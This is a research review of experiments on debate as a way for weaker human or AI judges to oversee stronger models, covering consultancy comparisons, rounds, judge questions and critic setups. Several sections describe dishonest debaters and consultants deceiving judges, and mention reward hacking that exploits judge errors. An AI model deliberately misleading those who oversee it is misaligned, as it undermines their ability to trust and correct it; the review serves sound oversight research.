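Under the simple payment scheme, judges who read arguments did slightly worse than those who didn't and were more often confidently wrong. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when abstaining paid better. Parrish and colleagues found no reliable effect of the arguments, the second verdict or the payment scheme on how often judges were right when they answered.

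### Who sent the alien ship?

Parrish and colleagues print one randomly chosen question in full. It asks the judge to identify the main concern of a ship, a machine that is carrying a group of captured humans through space. Both answers say the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, but the correct one says to its master and the wrong one says to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

The honest writer opens with quotations in which the machine begs a passenger, Kane, not to get hurt because its masters would be displeased, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest writer uses the same plea to argue that the masters are bounty hunters, who typically insist on undamaged captives.

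Two new writers then reply. The one attacking the honest argument calls it deceptive because it leaves out the masters' ill intent. This writer says the ship was a trap and adds a quotation comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare. The story supports this, but it isn't evidence of bounty hunters, since anyone who wanted captives might set a trap. The writer still has nothing from the story about bounty hunters and offers only "context clues".

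The writer attacking the dishonest argument does much better, quoting the machine's promise that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". That gives another reason for wanting the passengers unharmed, so the inference to bounty hunters no longer holds.

The reply brought up the line that mattered, as debate is meant to do. It may not have made much difference to a judge who had five minutes with the story, because searching the text for "bounty" would have raised the same doubt in a few seconds. The exchange also stops too early to test the dishonest side. Nobody asks that writer where the story mentions a hunter, and the honest side has no turn to explain why the trap is irrelevant.

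### How far the null results reach

The follow-up is a reasonable test of the simplest version of the independence explanation. In a sample of counter-arguments that the researchers checked, 90% of those for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. Judges therefore had real replies to read, but they still did no better.

The counter-arguments even seem to have favoured the honest side. On a ten-point scale, the researchers rated opening arguments 7.5 on average when they supported the correct answer and 7.2 when they supported the wrong one. For counter-arguments the averages were 7.9 and 7.1, so the gap grew from 0.3 to 0.8. These ratings cover only four passages, and the raters had read the stories, so a judge who hasn't read them may not see the same difference in quality.

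The study could still have missed a modest benefit. It had only 16 judges, and the published statistics on their confidence imply that the confidence analysis included just 13 of them. Parrish and colleagues had also picked the judges who did best when they could see the passage. These judges may be the quickest at finding answers themselves, and so have the least use for a debate.

Access to the passage limits the results in another way. Under the simple scheme, judges who saw quotations but no arguments got 81% of their answers right, not far below the 89.1% that Pang and colleagues found for a majority vote of unhurried readers. The comparison is rough, because those readers chose from four answers and couldn't abstain, but it suggests that arguments could raise accuracy by only a few percentage points. A judge who can't open the story depends much more on the debaters.

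The format also left out most of what people mean by a debate. Different people wrote the opening arguments and the counter-arguments, so neither side could plan ahead. Nobody could answer a counter-argument, and neither the judges nor the writers could ask questions. The two studies therefore provide very little evidence about cross-examination, or about the longer exchanges that Christiano had in mind.

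Some of the questions may also have been unsuitable. When one answer was plainly false, the honest writer could point to facts, and the dishonest writer had to lie or quote out of context. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Several raters thought these were open to debate, so a judge who picked the "wrong" answer may not have been deceived.

After the second result, Bowman was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task with these limits on time and discussion. The group later hid the passage from the judge and had live debaters respond to each other and to the judge. Judges in that setup were right 84% of the time.

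### Did judges need evidence rather than argument?

The judges may have been short of evidence rather than argument, which would also explain both results. In the first study, accuracy rose when judges got quotations and didn't rise further when they got arguments. The second study is a cleaner test because both groups of judges had quotations from the story, but only one also had the writers' prose. The prose had no measurable benefit.

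Research on fact-checking suggests the same thing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. Some participants saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, some saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, and some saw two explanations, one for each side, which the researchers compare to a single-turn debate. The table separates the claims that ChatGPT got right when it gave a single explanation (78% of them) from those it got wrong.

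| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| An explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw a single explanation often believed it even when it was wrong. Seeing both sides raised accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong from 35% to 56%, but lowered it on the claims ChatGPT got right. Over all the claims, accuracy works out at roughly 69% for people who saw both sides, compared with 73% for people who only read the paragraphs. The differences between those two groups weren't significant, and each group had only 16 people.

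One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim and said he ranks fifth when arguing against it, citing Wikipedia both times. A reader who has only these arguments can't tell which number is wrong. A longer argument wouldn't necessarily help, but the source paragraph that gives his rank would settle the question.

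This was a weak form of debate, though. In about 27% of the reasons participants gave, the two explanations supported the same answer because ChatGPT failed to argue for its assigned side. A more capable dishonest debater would presumably have made judging harder.

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people also prefer evidence when they can get it easily. They gave 208 people an AI system's verdict on eight claims, with two source documents a click away. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions. Those who also received a written explanation were neither more nor less likely to follow the AI system's advice. But everybody had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved anyone's judgement.

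Explanations did reduce how much people read. Among participants who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. Judges in the first Parrish study could also have read less of the story when they were shown arguments, since they had 90 seconds to divide between the two. That would account for the small drop in accuracy when the arguments appeared.

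For the two Parrish studies, then, lack of evidence seems a better explanation than lack of replies. But evidence and argument are hard to separate. Writers who were each trying to win chose the quotations in these experiments, so a judge who saw only quotations was already getting part of a debate. Quotations also need interpreting, since both sides can use the same one, as they did with the alien ship's plea.

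More evidence doesn't always help, either. When Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, single consultants revealed 5.8% of it on average and pairs of debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were right less often with the consultants (74% against 84%). An opponent can quote an important passage that a dishonest consultant could leave out, so replies may help partly by showing the judge the right evidence.

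Longer debates about the same stories don't easily separate the two explanations either, because each extra round also reveals more of the story. Bowman (2023) gave this in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* as one reason the group wrote a new set of graduate-level science questions, which a judge can't answer just by reading a text.

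## Human judges in longer debates, with and without questions

After two null results, the New York University group changed several things at once. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, had live debaters answer each other, and let the judge ask questions and choose when to stop. Two later studies used AI debaters and fixed the length at three rounds, and one of them compared debates with and without questions from the judge. None of the three varied the number of rounds for human judges, so the studies show that people can learn from a multi-turn debate, but don't establish that the extra turns are necessary.

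### Live debaters and a judge who can stop

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal reasoning. The debates were about hard QuALITY questions, excluding any that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story.

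Each debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and says how probable each answer is.
2. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations.
3. The judge reads both statements, gives new probabilities, and can ask questions or make requests.
4. The judge ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round. From now on the debaters write one after the other, so the second can answer the first.

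The judge sees both debaters' statements at the same moment. Dishonest debaters often take longer to write, and the delay would give them away.

A judge's score is log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they finally assign to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they continued to another round. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. The rule heavily penalizes confidence in the wrong answer, since giving the correct answer only a 1% chance scores about −6.6. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth the penalty if it is likely to make them about 92% sure.

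| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human speakers, judges' accuracy was ten percentage points higher in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). The gap remained just significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges. But they didn't randomly assign sessions to the two formats. Debates began in February and consultancies in June, and the pool of participants changed in between. Human debate was the only format in which the average judge scored better than −1, the score for giving each answer a 50% probability at the start.

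Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But debaters wrote more per round than consultants did. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters of argument in a debate and 4,000 in a consultancy, so the judge read only about a tenth less in a debate.

Most of consultancy's trouble came from dishonest consultants, who fooled the judge 40% of the time.

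### Why judges got answers wrong

The researchers read every session with human speakers in which the judge chose the wrong answer. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and a single mistake can have several causes.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |
| Honest speaker left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
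| Judge missed a clear argument | 38% | 20% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |

So in a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped before anyone could respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. Overconfidence was probably part of the reason, since judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait one more round after the opening statements and whenever they change their minds.

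This is the study's closest evidence about the number of turns, and it is only suggestive. The researchers don't report how often judges who stopped after one round were right. That figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because judges presumably stop early when a question looks easy.

### Why did Pashkov sell the guns?

In one published transcript, the judge would have been wrong after one round. The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

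The honest debater first quotes a passage in which two arrested Cuban agents say that a "fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest debater quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge gives the wrong answer a 70% chance, partly because they carelessly missed that the honest debater's quotation mentions the weapons.

The judge then asks whether the fat little Russian is Pashkov, and why the ambulance in the same passage matters. The honest debater quotes Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, and explains that Pashkov needs the ambulance to swap places with an American colonel. The judge moves to 60% for the correct answer, then asks how the framing worked. The honest debater shows that Pashkov took an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car for the authorities to find, and points out that the dishonest debater's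 quotations all come from before he did this. The judge finishes at 99%.

In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer and the judge accepted it. Michael and colleagues say they picked these transcripts to make a point, so the transcripts are examples of what can happen and may not be typical. It is also hard to tell which part of the debate led the judge to the right answer. Questions brought out the self-description and the invoice, but the remark about the order of events was a rebuttal, and without an opponent nobody would have brought up the arrests.

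### When GPT-4 did the arguing

With GPT-4 as the speaker, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for how well it engaged with its opponent, compared with 2.5 for people.

The GPT-4 consultant was also bad at lying, which made it too easy a baseline for skilled deception. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Once they caught it in a clumsy lie, they knew it was defending the wrong answer, but when it was honest they could never be quite sure.

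The model's weakness may not be the whole explanation. Khan and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4 in their first trial with human judges, without any of the later improvements to its arguments, and debate beat consultancy. The disagreement could be due to their different prompts or to the small size of the earlier comparison, which involved only 163 sessions. These results are about 2023 models and are a poor guide to how today's models would debate.

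### More changed than the number of turns

The study with the 84% result differs in nearly every respect from the group's two-turn study, which had a null result, so comparing the two doesn't show that the extra turns made the difference.

| | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two turns for each answer | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
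| Debaters | Hired writers, with different people writing openings and counter-arguments | Mostly experienced debaters, who defended the same answer throughout |
| Judges | 16 freelancers | Participants who also took turns as debaters |
| Access to the story | All of it | Only the passages that debaters quoted |
| Time | Up to five minutes for each verdict | No limit |
| Questions from the judge | None | After every round |
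| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | One adviser, who was dishonest half the time |

Any of these could explain the difference in results. A debater who must defend their own opening, for example, has more reason to write it carefully. The judges in the later study also learned the correct answer after each session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

The last row shows that the two results don't really conflict. The two-turn study tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations, while the 2023 study tested whether a judge does better with two opposed speakers than with one. The 2023 study had no condition in which judges saw only the debaters' quotations, so it can't rule out that the quotations accounted for most of the benefit.

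Michael and colleagues list several of these differences and say that the accuracy figures aren't comparable. They also argue that open-ended length could improve debates largely regardless of how many turns the debaters take. If the judge can always ask for another round, a debater who lies risks having to defend the lie, so even a debate that stops after one round might benefit from the possibility of a second.

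### The same debates with and without the judge's questions

In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran the only one of these comparisons that isolates the effect of judge questioning. They again hid QuALITY stories from the judge, but the debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 drafts and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. Every debate had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote at the same time, using up to 150 words each.

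In *static* debate, a human judge read the finished transcript and gave a verdict. In *interactive* debate, the judge could also comment after each of the first two rounds. Twenty-one trained and selected judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions across static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy.

Judges were right about 88% of the time in both static and interactive debates, compared with 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers were surprised that interaction made no difference to accuracy, because a judge who can speak can steer the debate towards whatever is confusing them.

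The test could have missed a modest benefit. If the verdicts were spread evenly, each format had about 240, and chance could hide a true difference of five or six percentage points. A ceiling on accuracy is a less convincing explanation for the result, because individual judges had room to improve. When the researchers pooled several judges' verdicts on the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose to between 95% and 98%.

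The debaters' limitations may explain more. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line that would have settled the question. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better evidence, but the debater, GPT-4-Turbo, still has to find it. Failure to address the judge's concerns contributed to only 5% of wrong verdicts, although that figure includes static debates, where judges couldn't raise any.

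The result also applies only to letting judges ask questions. In the 2023 study, judges could reveal their current probabilities and extend the debate until they were satisfied. Here, judges had two chances to speak, and the debate always ended after the third round.

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with AI judges, whose accuracy was highest after one or two. They gave human judges three rounds so that a debater could criticise the opponent in the second and answer criticism in the third. In a survey partway through the project, none of the 16 judges who replied said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. These answers don't show that more rounds would make judges more accurate, and 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

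### Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues published the current evidence in October 2026. Their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges, recruited online, knew less than the model about subjects such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, but no story was hidden from them. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, in which the supervisor could understand the answer but doesn't know it.

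One pair of statements concerns American policy in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. In the first round, the honest debater cites Concorde and the 1973 ban, while the dishonest debater argues, in effect, that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't work. The debaters write each round simultaneously, but both have seen the two statements, so their openings already disagree to some extent. Direct replies begin in the second round.

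Each participant chose a statement, read one debate with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and chose again. The full project had 507 participants in five experiments, but the headline rise in accuracy (p = 0.028) comes from 92 of them. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a second verdict before discussing the debate with other judges, so their verdicts are also evidence on whether reading a debate improves accuracy.

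| What participants did | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Consulted a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

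The headline group had the largest gain of the three, but it also started lowest, which left more room to improve. Accuracy also rose in the other two groups, though neither gain was significant on its own. Across all three groups, 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one, raising accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%. This combined gain is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect on these judges than the headline group's gain. It is a real improvement, though guessing alone would get about 50%.

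Some of the improvement came from correcting misconceptions. The researchers balanced each group so that roughly half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never worked. In the headline group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among these participants and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the true belief.

Consultancy didn't help. Slightly more people dropped a right answer than corrected a wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. In the main debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68.

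Only the consultant took questions from the judge, so the debates helped without questions, and the chance to ask them wasn't enough to make a single adviser useful. Carro and colleagues also gave the consultant the same 100-word limit as each debater, so people who read a debate could see twice as much argument as people with a consultant. In the two earlier studies, the consultant's limit was twice a debater's.

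The final scores of the headline group (57.6%) and the consultancy group (48.8%) are also close enough that the gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence that debate helps people is stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy in this setting.

None of the five experiments included a single-turn debate, and the researchers asked for verdicts only before the first round and after the last. The published accuracy figures therefore don't show whether the opening statements were enough to change participants' minds or whether the replies persuaded them.

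### What a judge's questions add

The direct human evidence on judge questioning is therefore a single comparison, in which Khan and colleagues found no benefit. The case for questions rests mostly on researchers' incidental observations during their studies.

Michael and colleagues tried debates without judge interaction in their pilots and gave them up. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had dealt with a point, so opponents could draw them into arguing it again. Judges sometimes had a basic misunderstanding that nobody knew to correct. The debates also tended to end too soon, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. These problems seem to favor letting the judge speak, though the researchers don't report accuracy for the pilots, and the debates ended early partly because the debaters, rather than the judge, decided when to stop.

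Questions may have made no difference in the 2024 test partly because the number of rounds was fixed, so debates could not stop early. Human debaters may also make better use of questions than GPT-4-Turbo did. Nobody has tested either explanation with human judges.

Questions are probably more useful when the judge has only one adviser, or consultant, because no opponent points out what the consultant has omitted and the judge has to guess where to look. In Michael and colleagues' feedback sessions, judges learned to ask for the lines around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned, hoping to come across evidence against the consultant's answer. Dishonest consultants learned that they could simply say the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

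The 2024 results fit this loosely. Debate's lead over consultancy was clearer in the static version (p = 0.001), where GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant on the judge's behalf, than in the interactive version (p = 0.048), where judges asked their own questions. Since accuracy in debates was the same in both versions, the human questioners probably got a little more information from the consultant. Even so, failure to extract the key evidence contributed to 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies.

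An opponent who has read the story doesn't need to guess. That would explain why adding an opponent helped in all three studies, while adding questions to a debate made no measurable difference.

These studies did not test the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues proposed at OpenAI. The judge, not a debater, chose the questions, usually without knowing where the argument was weak. The debater answering had read everything said so far, so a dishonest one could tailor each answer to it.

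Neither Khan and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, even though their debaters were AIs.

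## AI judges when rounds are added or removed

AI judges make it easy to compare debates of different lengths on the same questions, because a model can judge each version with no memory of the other.

### One turn or three, on nine tasks

In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models acted as judges, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The team took 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. Three sets used the hidden-passage setting, with texts such as stories and Wikipedia articles. Five covered subjects like mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with nothing hidden, and the ninth added images.

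Judges did better with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. When a text was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B also did better with debate than answering directly without the text. Khan and colleagues had found a similar gain (76% with debate against 48% without). Judges did best, however, when they could read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did better on its own, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was the same model as the debaters and so had little to gain from them.

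Cutting the debates from three turns to one had no significant effect. By default, both debaters wrote at the same time, so in the one-turn debates each presumably wrote without seeing the other's argument. If so, this is the closest AI-judge test of whether one argument from each side is enough, and it provides no evidence that replies helped.

There are several possible reasons for this result. When the judge could not see the text, the opening quotations may have been enough to answer the question. Kenton and colleagues point out that AI judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. The debaters also had not been trained to debate, and with training they might make better use of later turns. Kenton and colleagues call the result a "mildly negative sign" for debate.

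The judge may also fail to use arguments that have already been made. The team read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. Another turn won't do much for a judge that can't follow the objection already made. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked the reading that suited its answer, which is the kind of trick cross-examination is meant to stop.

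Kenton and colleagues also compared simultaneous turns with sequential ones, in which the second speaker always gets the last word, and found no significant difference. Both versions included replies, so this comparison shows only that the order of speaking didn't matter much. They left out questions from the judge because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit from them with either human or AI judges.

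### A proposer and a critic

The most direct test of rebuttals followed from a study with mostly negative results. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers did at least as well as judges who also read the arguments. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument.

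Faulty answer keys caused part of the trouble. In one programming task, the program had to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. The range 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten entries, but the answer key had nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, so the judge was scored as wrong. When the team reviewed all 1,140 tasks in that benchmark, they found problems in 57%.

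For the study they published in May, Elasky and colleagues switched to 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. The judge could see the whole problem. Each debate had four stages:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees, with reasons.
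3. Both make two further speeches, writing at the same time in each round.
4. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct.

Neither participant has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, and both can win, because the critic wins by assessing the solution correctly. In the matching consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which prevents a judge from doing well by giving the same verdict every time. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is 80% accurate but catches no mistakes. Macro-F1 averages one score for how well the judge identifies correct solutions (0.89 here) and another for how well it identifies incorrect ones (0), which comes to 0.44. A perfect judge scores 1, and the gains below are in hundredths of a point.

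| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
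| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The last two results don't rule out a small benefit, since the study could easily have missed a gain of three to five points.

In the three pairings that improved, the judge mostly got better at rejecting bad solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly accepted 18.3% of all solutions after a consultancy and 8.3% after a debate. Reward hacking exploits this kind of error.

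The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing is partly due to the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks, which seems to have led it to reject correct solutions in consultancies. With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7.3 points. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, though the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance. Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, so the gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic.

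### Taking the rebuttals away

Elasky and colleagues then had the judges decide after the critic's opening assessment, without the later speeches.

| Debaters and judge | Same verdict with and without rebuttals | Judge's errors without rebuttals | Judge's errors with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.1% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
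| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 96.3% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 93.6% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

For the three pairings that gained from debate, verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases. Similar averages would be weaker evidence, because they could hide many changes in both directions. Even if every changed verdict with Claude Opus had been a correction, the rebuttals would have removed errors on only 6% of the puzzles.

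The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, was easier to sway. The rebuttals moved 104 of its verdicts from rejecting a solution to accepting it and 28 the other way, but its error rate hardly changed.

Leaving out the rebuttals also saves money. Once the proposer had written a solution, a full debate between the Gemini models cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared with $0.13 for a single critique. With Claude Opus, a full debate cost $1.55 and a single critique cost $0.76.

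The critics' mistakes help explain why the rebuttals made so little difference. A proposer most needs a rebuttal when the critic has attacked a correct solution. In the three pairings that gained, this happened on 0.8% to 3.5% of the tasks. The critic endorsed a wrong solution more often, on 7% to 20% of the tasks. The proposer and critic then agreed, so further speeches gave the judge no opposing case.

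Critics sometimes repeated an error even after the proposer had rebutted it well. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand but skipped the line that updates a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. The proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic repeated the same trace. In a grid puzzle, another critic misread a 6 as a 7 and repeated the misreading after the proposer had quoted the row again.

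Elasky and colleagues also tried letting the judge ask questions between rounds. This had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B, so they left it out of the main study. The finding agrees with Khan and colleagues' result, but a preliminary test on one model adds only a little evidence.

### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what it says.

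To help the judge, it isn't enough for a critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. In all five pairings, the critic models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but correctly assessed 76% to 91% of the solutions they checked. The pairings differed in how the critic compared with a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic for Qwen3-4B was only 0.7 points better. In the other three pairings the critic was clearly better, and judges who read its assessment scored within three points of the critic. The critic's ability therefore seems to set a rough limit on how much the judge can gain.

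The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts to see whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program or constructing a test. The table shows the share of correct verdicts where the judge had done so.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
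| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate did much less checking once a critic was involved, and summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Adding rebuttals seems to have made them check more often, particularly Qwen3-4B, but their verdicts didn't improve.

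In one of the gpt-oss debates, for example, the task was to count how many points on a grid to block, given a distance *n*. The proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 when *n* was 0. The critic pointed out this case in its final speech, although it misstated the program's output as 0. The judge then wrote a table claiming that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence. The judge could have confirmed the counterexample by working through the program, which was only three lines long.

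A Qwen3.5-35B judge handled a similar objection far better. A program was supposed to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total, and the critic argued that the program accepted totals that were too small to be possible. The judge worked through a three-node tree, got 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 instead of the smaller total requested, and rejected the program. Without the critic, the judge had rerun the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program.

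The two conditions are plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish them. Both conditions failed on the same two pairings, so the study can't show which matters more or whether either would be enough alone. Nobody checked Claude's labels by hand, though a drop from 82% to 16% is probably too large to be caused by labelling errors. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate.

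Other recent results also suggest that a strong debater can't make up for a weak judge. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the small Gemma-3-4B model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read Claude Opus 4.5's debates. All the debates had three turns, so we can't tell from them whether a shorter debate would have done less harm.

### The shortest format still includes a reply

Because Elasky and colleagues' shortest debate still includes a critique of the answer, their result on rebuttals doesn't show that single-turn debate works. The study also tested independently written arguments by having two consultants each write and defend a solution without seeing the other's. Compared with a single consultant, this raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717 for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and lowered it from 0.694 to 0.638 for the smaller one (p = 0.003). Adding a second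 one-sided argument was therefore not a substitute for a critique. This format differs from the one Parrish and colleagues tested, because the consultants could agree with each other and the judge assessed each solution separately.

Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from replies in 2024, whereas one reply mattered a lot here. The difference in tasks could explain this. With a two-choice question, each debater knows from the start which answer the opponent will defend and can attack it in the opening argument, but a critic has to read a program before it can find the bug.

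The critics in this study were also trying to be right, whereas debate is supposed to work even when one side is trying to mislead. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post about the research, said that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that safety research needs to test the adversarial version. The researchers agreed that their debates weren't adversarial. A critic rewarded for attacking correct solutions would give the proposer much more to rebut. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained critics to win and found that adding a rebuttal helped a judge they had deliberately weakened, but not their standard judge.

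### From no rounds to five

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each extra round on a different task in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*. The task was to judge whether a model had given a harmful response to a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. A critic points out the response's dangers, a defender challenges the critic's claims, and a judge scores the risk from 1 to 10. All three roles used the same small model, Qwen3-14B.

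The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels for 11,100 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Maximum rounds | Agreement with human labels | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $0.00012 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $0.00029 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $0.00036 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $0.00041 |
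| 4 | 0.726 | $0.00044 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $0.00047 |

The first round provided about three quarters of the improvement, and the next two added about 0.019 each. Because the defender answers the critic, the first round probably includes a reply, as the shortest debates in the Elasky study do. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline after three rounds to noise and accumulating errors. The decline is small, and they don't report how much the figures would vary across repeat runs, so three rounds may not be better than five.

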